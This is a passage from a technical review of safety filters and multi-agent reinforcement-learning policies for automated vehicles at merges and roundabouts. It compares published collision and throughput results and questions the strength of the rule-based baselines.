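Under RSS, a situation is dangerous if the distance is too short, and the car must then make a "proper response", which for a following car means braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns these rules into a formal model for mathematical verification, with separate safety theorems for cars traveling in the same direction and cars approaching each other head-on. A CAV can follow RSS perfectly and still be in a crash, in which case the responsibility lies with whoever did not respond properly.

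### Control barrier functions

A filter based on RSS has to decide only whether the distance is sufficient. Many newer filters use a control barrier function, which also limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining margin. Let $h(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, for example the gap to the nearest car minus a required clearance. The state is safe while $h(x) \ge 0$. For an action $u$, the filter requires

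$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. A car that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition stays there, a property called forward invariance. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) sets out the theorem. The filter usually works by projection, so it looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the policy proposed.

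The theorem helps only if some available action satisfies the condition, and limited braking can rule this out. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary one, and $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second. The filter does not intervene until the margin falls below 6.9 metres, because the condition allows this speed at larger margins. But at a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop. When the filter first requires braking, no available action satisfies the condition, and the car hits the stationary one at about 38 kilometres per hour.

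Engineers can reduce $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.43h$, braking never exceeds 6 metres per second squared in this example, but the filter starts to slow the car 32 metres away, twice the distance the car needs to stop. A setting that works at 50 kilometres per hour fails at a higher speed, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) tackles both problems in adaptive cruise control, using conditions that adjust when the limits on braking or acceleration change.

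Barrier conditions can also shape the reward. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) penalised a policy during training according to how far its actions violated the condition. They compared this with penalties for short distances and for low time-to-collision. They simulated a four-way intersection where small model vehicles, all CAVs, drove at up to 1 metre per second. Each policy's score was the number of vehicles that reached their exit, minus the number of collisions and a small deduction for rough driving.

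| Penalty based on | Average score over all settings | Best score | How much a filter would still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time-to-collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column refers to the best-scoring policy of each kind. The best scores are a fairer comparison than the averages, which include many poor settings that nobody would use on a road. The barrier penalty's best score is only slightly better than time-to-collision's. The barrier penalty also worked well at every setting tested, which is the more useful result because it would save engineers much of the tuning. The score is a poor measure of safety, because one successful trip makes up for one collision.

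### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve the problem of impossible demands by changing what the filter measures. For each action that a car might take now, the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle then braked as hard as it could and steered along its route until it stood still. The smallest clearance at any point in this prediction is the backup value, $B$. The filter requires

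$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

where $k$ counts steps of a tenth of a second, and $\lambda$ is the share of the backup value that the car may use up in one step.

In the earlier example, the car needs 16 metres to stop. If it is 23 metres away, its backup value is about 7 metres. Holding speed for one more step would reduce this by 1.4 metres, or 20%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, which corresponds to the $\alpha(h) = 2h$ of that example, the filter intervenes at this point instead of 16 metres later. If the car brakes fully, it follows the prediction exactly and the backup value does not fall. Full braking is therefore always permitted, as long as the car was safe to begin with. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

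Each car runs its own filter and broadcasts its state and route once per step, so any two nearby cars calculate the same pair of braking paths. Suppose these paths come within 3.1 metres of each other and the required clearance is 0.1 metres. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two cars may together use up half of the remaining 3 metres. The filters divide this 1.5 metres between the cars, giving more to the one approaching the other. Neither filter needs information about how the other car will use its share.

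The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's choice and checks the result exactly. If it finds no permitted action, the car brakes fully. When the cars shared the calculation, it took 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 milliseconds available. A central computer doing the calculation for all cars at once was too slow with about 20 or more vehicles.

### From training to recorded traffic

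Xu and colleagues tested the method in four stages, using simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany. The speed limit was 50 kilometres per hour. The tests did not include a highway ramp, but a car entering a roundabout also has to find a gap in moving traffic.

The first stage used no filter. The researchers compared three safety rewards: one penalised low time-to-collision, another used a one-step barrier condition, and the third used the backup value. They trained ten policies with each reward, five on each of two maps, and tested every policy on both maps.

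| Safety reward | Collisions per km, known map | Collisions per km, new map | Vehicles per second, known map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup value | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

On the known map, the one-step barrier was only slightly better than time-to-collision, and on the new map it was worse. Looking ahead to a standstill improved safety more on the known map, but on the new map even the safest policies collided more than once every two kilometres.

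Policies trained with the safest reward also drove more slowly, at 38% to 40% of the speed limit at the end of training, compared with 47% to 51% for the others. This difference hardly appears in throughput, because a vehicle that crashed in the simulation had to start again on a new route, so the faster policies lost some of the trips that their speed would have gained.

For the second stage, the researchers deliberately chose ten unsafe policies, taken from an early point in training with the time-to-collision reward, and ran them with different filters on both maps. The last column shows how often a car had to fall back to full braking per 1,000 vehicle decisions.

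| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles per second | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Backup value | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

With a one-step filter, every collision came after a step in which the filter's condition had become impossible to meet. Replacing the policy's action with full braking was equally safe and nearly as fast, but this method intervened twenty times as often, which passengers would notice.

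Throughput rose from 0.87 to 1.20 vehicles per second with the filter, but a filter would add less to a fully trained policy. The fully trained time-to-collision policies from the first stage averaged 1.00 across the two maps without a filter, so the gain over them is about 20%. Most of that gain probably comes from trips that no longer end in a crash.

In the third stage, training continued with the filter switched on and a penalty each time it changed an action. No vehicle collided during this training. When the researchers then tested the policies without the filter, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre and throughput had risen from 0.86 to 1.02. Policies that instead continued training without a filter, under the time-to-collision reward, had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training and 0.59 afterwards. When the filter was switched back on, it changed 6.1% of the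 actions of the policies retrained with it, compared with 13.7% before retraining. A penalty and a filter therefore work better together than either does alone, because the filter prevents crashes while the policy is still learning and the penalty trains the policy not to depend on the filter.

The fourth stage compared filtered policies with human drivers. The researchers took recordings of 1,264 cars and vans at the roundabout, which covered 115 kilometres in total. They replaced each vehicle with a simulated CAV that entered at the same moment and speed and followed the same route. The median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and no CAV collided.

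About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles entered the ring. Only 2.0% of the CAVs stopped at the entry, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. Human drivers pulled out half the time when the next car in the ring was 3.9 seconds away, while CAVs did so when it was 1.4 seconds away. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it let CAVs pull out even if a car already in the ring had to brake for them. In one case that car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. Some of the 14% saving therefore comes from ignoring a rule that the human drivers obeyed. The CAVs' ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk.

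### What the guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents collisions whatever the policy does, even on roads the policy was not trained on. The proof depends on three assumptions. The vehicles must move exactly as a simplified equation of motion predicts. Every vehicle, including any that joins later, must start in a state from which it can still avoid a collision. All the vehicles must be cooperative CAVs whose messages always arrive without delay.

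The simulations satisfied all three conditions and moved the vehicles with the same equation that the proof uses. The theorem predicts zero collisions under those conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. It would be weak as a statistical test, because even if each of the ten policies in the fourth stage drove the full 115 kilometres, the rule of three would only rule out rates above one collision in about 380 kilometres.

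The required clearances of 10 centimetres between vehicles and 2 centimetres to the edge of the lane leave little room for error on a real road. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between two checks, and the proof covers only the moments of the checks. A wet road that lengthens the braking distance by a metre would more than use up the 10-centimetre clearance, unless the engineers had assumed weaker brakes from the start.

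The last assumption does not hold in mixed traffic, because human drivers do not broadcast a route or commit to braking along it. Xu and colleagues leave such traffic to future work. A filter that allowed for the worst a human driver might do would need distances closer to the 78 metres of the cautious RSS example, and it would reject many of the short gaps that saved time at the roundabout.

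## Results of simulated comparisons at merges

Most studies that compare merging policies simulate human drivers, usually with IDM for car-following and MOBIL for lane changes. Researchers typically find fewer collisions and faster traffic with their learned policy than with a rule-based baseline. How much these results mean depends on the traffic density, the share of cars that were CAVs and the safety checks that ran alongside each controller.

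### Fewer collisions on a nearly empty road

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, used the SUMO simulator to model a ramp that joins a two-lane, 10-kilometre motorway. In their method, each CAV keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour and updates it after each interaction:

$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,T_{\text{old}} + 0.6\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the neighbour's latest action helped the CAV and 0 if it did not. Scores start at 0.5. While a neighbour's score is at least 0.4, the CAV looks for a joint manoeuvre and counts part of the neighbour's reward as its own. If the score is below 0.4, the CAV plans for itself and estimates what the neighbour will do.

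One unhelpful action lowers a score from 0.5 to 0.2, and one helpful action then raises it to 0.68. With these constants, the latest action alone determines whether the score is above or below 0.4, and therefore whether the CAV cooperates. Earlier behaviour affects only how heavily the CAV weighs the neighbour's reward.

The researchers tested total demands of 300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour, with a fifth of the vehicles coming from the ramp, at penetration rates of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. They ran each combination for five hours with each of ten random seeds. The rule-based baseline used fixed rules for cooperative merging. They also tested CAVs that learned without coordinating, and a method that uses trust and game theory but no learning.

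With only CAVs on the road and 900 vehicles an hour, the collision rate was 5.2% with the rules, 4% with uncoordinated learning, about 3.2% with game theory and 2.5% with Trust-MARL. Compared with the rules, Trust-MARL reduced average travel time from 780 to 700 seconds and jerk by almost half. About 180 cars an hour came from the ramp, so each collision rate is based on roughly 9,000 merges, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

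The low speeds are harder to explain, because the road was at less than a quarter of its capacity. With 900 vehicles an hour over two lanes, each lane carried 450, and it could carry roughly 2,000 with the 1.2-second headway used for the simulated drivers. At the drivers' desired speed of 108 kilometres per hour, the 10 kilometres should take 333 seconds. A time of 780 seconds means an average of only 46 kilometres per hour, which Trust-MARL raised to 51.

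Pan and colleagues attribute the delay under the rules to queues behind cars that hesitate to merge. But a merge that causes such queues at this flow is working very badly, and Trust-MARL removed only about 18% of the delay. In another test, demand peaked at 1,250 vehicles an hour, and Trust-MARL got 10% to 15% more vehicles through the bottleneck in the first 90 minutes than the next-best controller. Two lanes should carry that demand under almost any controller, so this gain also comes from comparison with traffic that should not have jammed.

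A collision rate of 2.5% is one crash in every 40 merges. With human drivers only, the rate was 10.5%, far higher than on real ramps. The reward may partly explain the learned policy's crashes. A car loses 1 point when it is within 4 metres of the car ahead and 1 point for each metre per second below its desired speed. There is no separate penalty for a collision. A car travelling 3 metres behind another at 30 metres per second therefore scores the same as one that keeps a safe distance at 29.

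The paper also tries to separate the contributions of trust, game theory and learning, but the table for this test contradicts the main results. It lists "reductions" in collisions, relative to the rules, of 2.1% for game theory alone, 1.7% for learning alone, 1.5% for the two together and 1.2% for the full method. If the label is correct, the full method, which does best in the main results, reduces collisions least. The paper's text treats the 1.2% as a collision rate, but the main comparison gives 2.5%. The text also describes the 3.8% in the travel-time column as a reduction, although the same column gives 6.8% for game theory alone.

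In the main comparison, Trust-MARL's collision rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of the rule-based method. The game-theoretic method, which uses no learning, had a rate 2.0 points lower than the rule-based method, so a better hand-written method could achieve about three-quarters of the safety gain.

### Dense traffic and unfinished merges

Teng and colleagues tested their learned policy, CARGO, in much tighter traffic. They used highway-env, a lightweight open-source simulator, with a 520-metre main road and a 100-metre merging section. Each episode starts with vehicles moving at 20 to 30 metres per second in the first 220 metres, half of them on the ramp. Light traffic means 4 to 6 vehicles, medium 6 to 8 and dense 8 to 10. About half the vehicles are CAVs. In dense traffic, cars on each road start roughly 50 metres apart, or 2 seconds at 25 metres per second.

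Every method ran on the same 300 test episodes at each density. An episode succeeds only if every ramp car merges and there are no collisions. The table gives success and crash rates, as percentages of episodes, for four of the eight methods. CARGO builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and MPC is model predictive control.

| Method | Light: success | Light: crash | Medium: success | Medium: crash | Dense: success | Dense: crash |
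|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 88.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 4.7 |
| MAPPO | 78.7 | 10.7 | 48.3 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Safe-MAA2C | 83.3 | 2.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| MPC | 73.7 | 16.7 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 18.7 | 45.0 |

The best policy therefore failed in more than two-thirds of dense episodes. In most failures, which made up 64% of all episodes, no cars collided but at least one ramp car had not merged by the end. Success is defined strictly, since all four or five cars have to merge. If each car had the same independent chance, a 31% success rate per episode would correspond to 75% to 79% per car, which is still poor for a manoeuvre that drivers have to complete.

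Teng and colleagues report that in dense traffic, CARGO had 66% more successes than MPC, the best baseline for success, and 56% fewer crashes than Safe-MAA2C, the best baseline for crashes. Using the best baseline for each measure makes these figures conservative. For example, CARGO had 90% fewer crashes than MPC.

In light traffic, CARGO had six crashes in 300 episodes and Safe-MAA2C had seven, a negligible difference. In dense traffic, CARGO had 14 crashes to Safe-MAA2C's 32, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At medium density, CARGO succeeded in only seven more episodes than MAPPO but crashed far less often.

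MPC succeeded more often in dense traffic than any learned method except CARGO, but it crashed in almost half the episodes. One learned method crashed in 73%. The choice of learned method therefore mattered more than whether the control was learned or hand-written.

CARGO's results also depended heavily on the details of its training. Removing the reward for influencing other cars in ways that help the team cut success in dense traffic from 31% to 2.3%. Dividing responsibility for risk equally among the cars reduced average speed from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second and success to 13%. Without the step that corrects risky policy updates, crashes rose from 4.7% to 14.3%. Even in light traffic, replacing that step with a standard method that automatically adjusts the safety penalty cut success from 88% to 30% and raised crashes from 2% to 23%.

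Safe-MAA2C comes from *Deep multi-agent reinforcement learning for highway on-ramp merging in mixed traffic* (Chen et al., 2023), which several later studies draw on. All the CAVs share one learned policy. A priority-based safety supervisor then checks their intended actions, starting with the cars in the most urgent positions, such as those near the end of the ramp. It predicts the next few steps and replaces any action that would lead to a collision.

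In light traffic, Safe-MAA2C crashed in 2.3% of episodes, compared with 10.7% for MAPPO, which has no supervisor. In dense traffic, the two rates were almost equal. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also use different learning algorithms. Dense traffic may leave the supervisor with no safe action to choose, as it can with other safety filters.

### How many cars need to cooperate

A policy that coordinates several cars has few to coordinate if most of the traffic is human-driven. Ibork and colleagues measured how this affects Z-Merge by varying the penetration rate from 5% to 60%. They combined SUMO with MOSAIC, a simulator that models the radio messages.

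Z-Merge was compared in simulation with three other methods. In the first, a learned policy controls lane changes. In the second, which does not appear to be learned, cars on the main road slow down to open gaps. The third, Wu and colleagues' PPO policy, combines both manoeuvres. For Z-Merge and the first two methods, the table shows the percentage of ramp vehicles that merged without colliding or stopping, and the percentage of CAVs that collided.

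| CAVs | Z-Merge: merged | Z-Merge: collided | Lane changes: merged | Lane changes: collided | Gaps: merged | Gaps: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5 | 6.27 | 7.9 | 11.26 | 16.4 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 25.3 | 5.31 | 28.2 | 9.06 | 20.9 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 51.2 | 4.99 | 43.4 | 6.88 | 28.2 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 85.2 | 4.26 | 76.5 | 3.52 | 45.5 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 93.3 | 2.66 | 89.5 | 2.14 | 59.4 | 0.07 |

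At 5% and 10%, Z-Merge was no more successful than the best of the other methods. Its lead was largest, about 8 to 9 percentage points, at 20% and 40%, and fell to 4 points at 60%. Average speed rose from 10.7 metres per second at 5% to 23.3 at 60% under Z-Merge, but stayed near 9 under gap control.

Gap control was by far the safest method. At a penetration rate of 60%, fewer than one in 1,000 CAVs collided under gap control, compared with 27 in 1,000 under Z-Merge. However, gap control slowed traffic and left many cars stopped on the ramp. Neither controller was better on every measure, and a road authority that put safety first could reasonably reject Z-Merge for its collisions and gap control for its queues.

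The low success rates at 5% are also partly due to the simulated drivers. Nearly all the ramp vehicles are human-driven at that penetration rate, so more than four in five simulated drivers must have stopped or crashed. Part of the improvement at higher penetration rates comes from replacing drivers who usually failed to merge.

Demand may explain some of this. Ibork and colleagues report it as 3,600 vehicles an hour in each main-road lane, while the highest flow Han and colleagues measured in Nanjing was 2,080. If the simulated figure is per lane, the main road was overloaded even without traffic from the ramp.

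The paper does not state how many runs these averages include. Its text also gives a collision rate of 21.2% for Wu and colleagues' policy at 5% penetration, while its table gives 6.3%. The table is probably right, because its numbers match the paper's claim that Z-Merge reduced collisions by up to 57%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, found benefits at lower penetration rates on a road where some lanes end and cars have to merge much as they do from a ramp. The rule-based baseline combined CACC for following with SUMO's lane-changing model at its most cooperative setting, which should in principle perform well. The learned policy, DIACC, has one network that treats other CAVs differently from human drivers, because only CAVs share their decisions.

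DIACC was trained with 25 vehicles, 40% of them CAVs, on a 1.3-kilometre road with a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, then tested on a different layout with 20 to 40 vehicles. Where a quarter of the lanes ended, DIACC was 10% to 31% faster than the rules. It also had no safety-critical events, which include collisions, emergency braking and very short distances or times-to-collision, while the rules had them at rates of 2% to 15%.

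The results were less consistent where half the lanes ended. The table shows three of the test settings. The first has a larger share of aggressive drivers than the training setting had.

| Vehicles and CAV share | Speed, rules | Speed, DIACC | Safety-critical events, rules | Safety-critical events, DIACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 40% CAVs | 15.0 m/s | 15.9 m/s | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 30, 30% CAVs | 10.5 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 20.3% | 20.0% |
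| 40, 20% CAVs | 10.5 m/s | 12.7 m/s | 16.0% | 8.8% |

DIACC was faster in all three rows but safer only in the last. In the first, it was 6% faster but had more than twice as many safety-critical events. In the second, it was 37% faster but no safer. Comparing only average speed would have clearly favored the learned policy in all three.

DIACC also includes a safety module with written rules. Based on gaps and time-to-collision, the module can cancel a lane change, make the car brake or prevent it from accelerating before an action takes effect. Liu and colleagues compared versions with and without the module during training and found that collisions fell faster and more steadily with it. Their test results for the complete controller do not separate the module's contribution from the network's.

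### Zero collisions with a safety check in place

*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) has the same difficulty. Mu, Zhang and Park trained CAVs to change lanes so that they could follow one another at a headway of 1 second instead of 1.5. The study has no ramp, but changing lanes also depends on whether a gap is safe to enter. They wrote their own simulator, in which 24 vehicles drive on a three-lane road for 80 seconds.

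The study compared three learned policies with two rule-based ones, MOBIL and Greedy. Greedy changes lanes only if MOBIL approves and the move brings the car closer to another CAV. The table compares both rules with the main learned policy, CNN-QMIX, over 100 test episodes at each penetration rate.

| | MOBIL | Greedy | CNN-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs in a platoon, 12.5% penetration | 10% | 28% | 35% |
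| CAVs in a platoon, 50% penetration | 70% | 79% | 89% |
| Vehicles per hour per lane, 12.5% | 1,440 | 1,454 | 1,457 |
| Vehicles per hour per lane, 50% | 1,809 | 1,884 | 1,909 |
| Lowest time-to-collision, 50% | 4.3 s | 5.2 s | 4.6 s |

The learned policy formed the most platoons, but this made little difference to traffic. At 12.5% penetration, only three of the 24 vehicles were CAVs. The learned policy put a quarter more of them in platoons than Greedy did, which added 3 vehicles an hour to a lane's estimated capacity. At 50%, the gain was 25 vehicles an hour, or 1.3%. These gains are indirect estimates, because Mu and colleagues calculated capacity from the spacing between cars and did not count vehicles on a full road. Greedy changed lanes less often and kept a longer minimum time-to-collision at every penetration rate.

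None of the learned policies had a collision, while MOBIL had collisions in up to 2% of episodes, or two in 100. Every controller faced the same 100 starting situations, so if MOBIL and a learned policy were equally safe and had two collisions between them, MOBIL would have both one time in four. By the rule of three, no collisions in 100 episodes is also compatible with a true collision rate of 3%. Six collisions for MOBIL and none for the learned policy would be unlikely to occur by chance, but at a rate of 2%, observing six would take about 300 episodes.

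A larger test would still not have compared safety fairly, because the learned policies ran with two checks that MOBIL lacked. The first blocked any lane change that would leave less than 2.5 seconds to a collision with a vehicle in the new lane. The second stopped two CAVs from moving into the same gap at once. MOBIL relied on its own limit on how hard the car behind would have to brake.

All the reported rule-based collisions happened during lane changes, when these checks apply. Greedy used both checks, so its collision rate would show how much they contributed, but the paper doesn't report it separately. The three learned policies used different networks or ways of combining the cars' values, yet none of them had a collision, which also suggests that the shared checks account for much of their safety.

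*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) describes one car trained to drive among simulated human drivers on a three-lane highway, without radio messages or a ramp. The best policy, the hybrid one, sets the car's speed freely but changes lanes only by choosing a ready-made manoeuvre, called an option, that takes about five seconds. The car may start a manoeuvre only if the gaps to surrounding vehicles meet a braking condition, and it abandons the manoeuvre if the condition later fails.

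The condition amounts to the minimum distance in responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) with no response time and equal braking for both cars, plus a fixed margin. The gap must exceed this margin even if the car behind is slower. If both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared, a car doing 30 metres per second behind one doing 20 needs a gap of at least 42 metres plus the margin. The condition also limits the speeds the policy can choose.

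De Cooman and Suykens trained ten policies of each kind, chose the best one for testing, and ran ten episodes in each traffic condition, from nearly empty to congested. The learned policies did better than a cautious combination of IDM and MOBIL in every condition. In traffic denser than any used in training, the best results came from the hybrid policy and a policy that also controlled its sideways movement freely. The latter often changed lanes too abruptly, whereas the hybrid policy's ready-made manoeuvres stayed smooth.

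No learned policy crashed, even during training. An untrained policy chooses almost at random, so the braking condition must have prevented collisions, and it would presumably do the same for a hand-written controller. Learning improved the driving here within the limits set by that condition.

### Where learned policies gained most

Across these studies, the gains were clearest in traffic dense enough that cars needed to cooperate. CARGO's crash rate was 15 percentage points below MPC's in light traffic, 31 points below in medium traffic and 40 points below in dense traffic. Its lead in completed merges rose from 14 points in light traffic to 28 in medium traffic, then fell to 12 in dense traffic, where the road was too full for most episodes to succeed. In the lane-closure tests, DIACC's largest speed gain over rule-based driving was 37%, in one of the more crowded settings where half the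 lanes ended.

Learned policies gained least when there were few CAVs. Z-Merge had no advantage in merge success at 5% or 10% CAVs, and at 12.5% the learned platooning policy left road capacity almost unchanged. DIACC raised speed by 21% with only 20% CAVs, which shows that a policy can help without controlling most of the traffic, but one result at a lane closure is weak evidence for ramps. Light traffic also leaves little to gain if the baseline works well. Trust-MARL gained more only because its baseline produced long delays and frequent crashes at a demand that an ordinary motorway would handle easily.

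The two studies in which learned policies had no collisions, one on platooning and one on ready-made manoeuvres, both placed written limits on what the policy could do. DIACC had a similar module, and Safe-MAA2C had its supervisor. These comparisons measure a learned policy together with a safety check, so their safety results can be attributed to learning only if the baseline has the same check.

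CARGO comes closest to a test of learning alone, because its trained policy drives without the models of influence and risk used in training. It was the safest method in its study, but about one in 21 dense-traffic episodes had a crash.

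## Whether the rule-based baselines are strong enough

A learned policy can beat a rule-based baseline because it learned a better way to drive, or because little effort went into the baseline. Readers can seldom tell which from published merge studies.

Learned policies and rule-based baselines rarely get equal preparation. Yin and colleagues trained each policy for a million decisions on the task they later tested, and Knox and colleagues found that researchers commonly adjust the reward as well. Baselines often run on published default parameters, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that users of IDM and MOBIL set them arbitrarily. Plain IDM was also not designed for merging, so a study that relies on it at a ramp tests it outside its purpose.

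Default values are sometimes good. When Ivanchev and colleagues tuned their two controllers, they ran the search for up to 100 rounds with 50 candidate settings in each. For the ordinary cruise control, they found settings that were safer than the default and no slower. For enhanced IDM, the default was already on the frontier for safety and comfort, and the search could improve only its energy efficiency. Without such a search, a reader cannot know whether a study's default baseline already performed well or could have been improved by tuning.

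### Simulated crashes and real ones

A very high crash rate is one sign that something is wrong with a baseline or with the traffic around it. In Pan and colleagues' tests of Trust-MARL, the rule-based controller crashed in 5.2% of merges and the simulated human drivers in 10.5%.

Real crash statistics usually count distance, not merges. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, cite two figures for human drivers: one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States as a whole, and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. If $D$ is the distance per crash, $d$ the distance between merges and $f$ the share of crashes that happen at merges, the crash rate per merge is

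$$p = \frac{f\,d}{D}$$

The table assumes that a driver merges once every 20 kilometres.

| Crash rate used | Share of crashes at merges | Crashes per merge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 1 in 410,000 |
| United States | 100% | 1 in 41,000 |
| San Francisco | 100% | 1 in 1,240 |

The estimate in the last row is deliberately far too high, since it uses the crash rate from crowded city streets and counts every crash as a merging crash, but it is still only 0.08%. The simulated human drivers crashed 130 times as often as that, the rule-based controller about 65 times as often, and Trust-MARL, at 2.5%, about 31 times as often. If drivers merged only once every 100 kilometres, the estimate would rise to 0.4%, and Trust-MARL's crash rate would still be about six times that.

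Part of the gap arises because simulators record every contact, while police reports miss many scrapes. Some tests also use unusually hard merges. CARGO's dense episodes put four or five ramp cars into tight traffic, and its crash rate was 4.7% per episode, or roughly 1% per merge. But Pan and colleagues' road was at less than a quarter of its capacity, and neither explanation plausibly accounts for a factor of 130. Their simulated drivers do not merge as people do, and no engineer would deploy a controller that crashed once in 19 merges, so halving that crash rate is weak evidence for learned policies.

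Simulated collision rates can be much lower. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy by self-play, in which copies of the same network drive all the traffic. When the policy was set to drive cautiously, its cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, over three times the distance Americans drive per police-reported crash. But every car in the simulation used the same cautious policy, so none had to deal with human drivers.

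The simulated traffic can also cause crashes that count against the policy. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded drives, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They reviewed each one and blamed 104 on the IDM-controlled traffic, which sometimes swerved straight into the policy's car. In another 78, the car was already in a collision when the scenario began, typically with a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were judging their own work, but even with a generous allowance for bias, the simulator was responsible for most of the collisions.

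Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that their best policy trained without human data collided in 7.6% of scenarios with IDM traffic and was at fault in half of those collisions.

### One driver model in several roles

Many merge studies use IDM and MOBIL for the baseline, the simulated human drivers and the traffic in which the learned policy trains. This overlap can favour either the learned policy or the baseline.

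Training and testing among the same simulated drivers helps the learned policy because it can learn exactly how they react. Suppose a ramp car pulls in 6 metres ahead of a main-road car that is travelling 5 metres per second faster. An IDM car with no reaction delay starts braking at once, and braking at 2.1 metres per second squared is enough to avoid contact. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react would close 7.5 metres before braking and hit the ramp car. A policy trained among IDM cars earns a full reward for this cut-in, and the cut-in counts as a success in a test among IDM cars.

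Two recent papers describe this kind of behavior in learned policies. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a policy trained with PPO tends to overfit to the drivers it trained against. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies scored lower than the original on benchmarks, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

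A baseline built on IDM benefits when the surrounding cars also follow IDM. nuPlan, a public benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, can either replay the recorded traffic or let IDM control the other vehicles. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scores 89.9 out of 100 in replayed traffic but only 82.8 among IDM cars. The best-known IDM-based planner loses less than a point. Some of the difference may come from Diffusion Planner's training on recordings, in which other cars never react.

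*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with vehicles driven by a model trained on recorded traffic. On a measure of how varied the vehicles' paths were, recorded traffic scored 0.988, the new model 0.987 and IDM 0.841. IDM cars almost never hit one another, but 2.33% of them hit the vehicle under test, compared with 1.45% for the new model, because IDM responds only to whatever is directly ahead. Peng and colleagues conclude that the new traffic shows the strengths of learned planners more clearly. It may also unfairly favour them, since the traffic and some of the planners learned from similar recordings with similar methods.

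### What a better rule did on nuPlan

The clearest test of the weak-baseline argument comes from general automated driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared rule-based and learned planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each. The score combines progress, time-to-collision, speed limits and comfort, and usually drops to zero if the planner causes a collision. When IDM also controlled the surrounding traffic, plain IDM scored 77 and the best learned planner scored 72.

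The researchers then improved IDM without any learning. At each step, their planner, PDM-Closed, tries 15 versions of IDM, which combine five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed, simulates each version for four seconds and follows the one it rates highest. If that version would still collide within two seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92. It scored 86 without the forecast of others' movements, 88 with a single target speed and 89 with a single lane position.

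A few pages of hand-written logic added 15 points to the usual baseline's score. A learned planner that scored 85 in 2023 would have beaten that baseline by 8 points but lost by 7 to PDM-Closed, a better version of the same rule. Some of PDM-Closed's lead may come from its scoring formula, which closely resembles the benchmark's own.

Learned planners have since overtaken it. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from Poudel and colleagues' *CARL*, trained a policy with PPO on 500 million steps. It rewarded little except progress along the route and ended the episode after any serious mistake. Its main model came within two points of PDM-Closed. *DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, went further. It trained its policy, DriveRL, for about 52 billion steps, or some 330 years of driving, half of it in replayed traffic and half among IDM cars.

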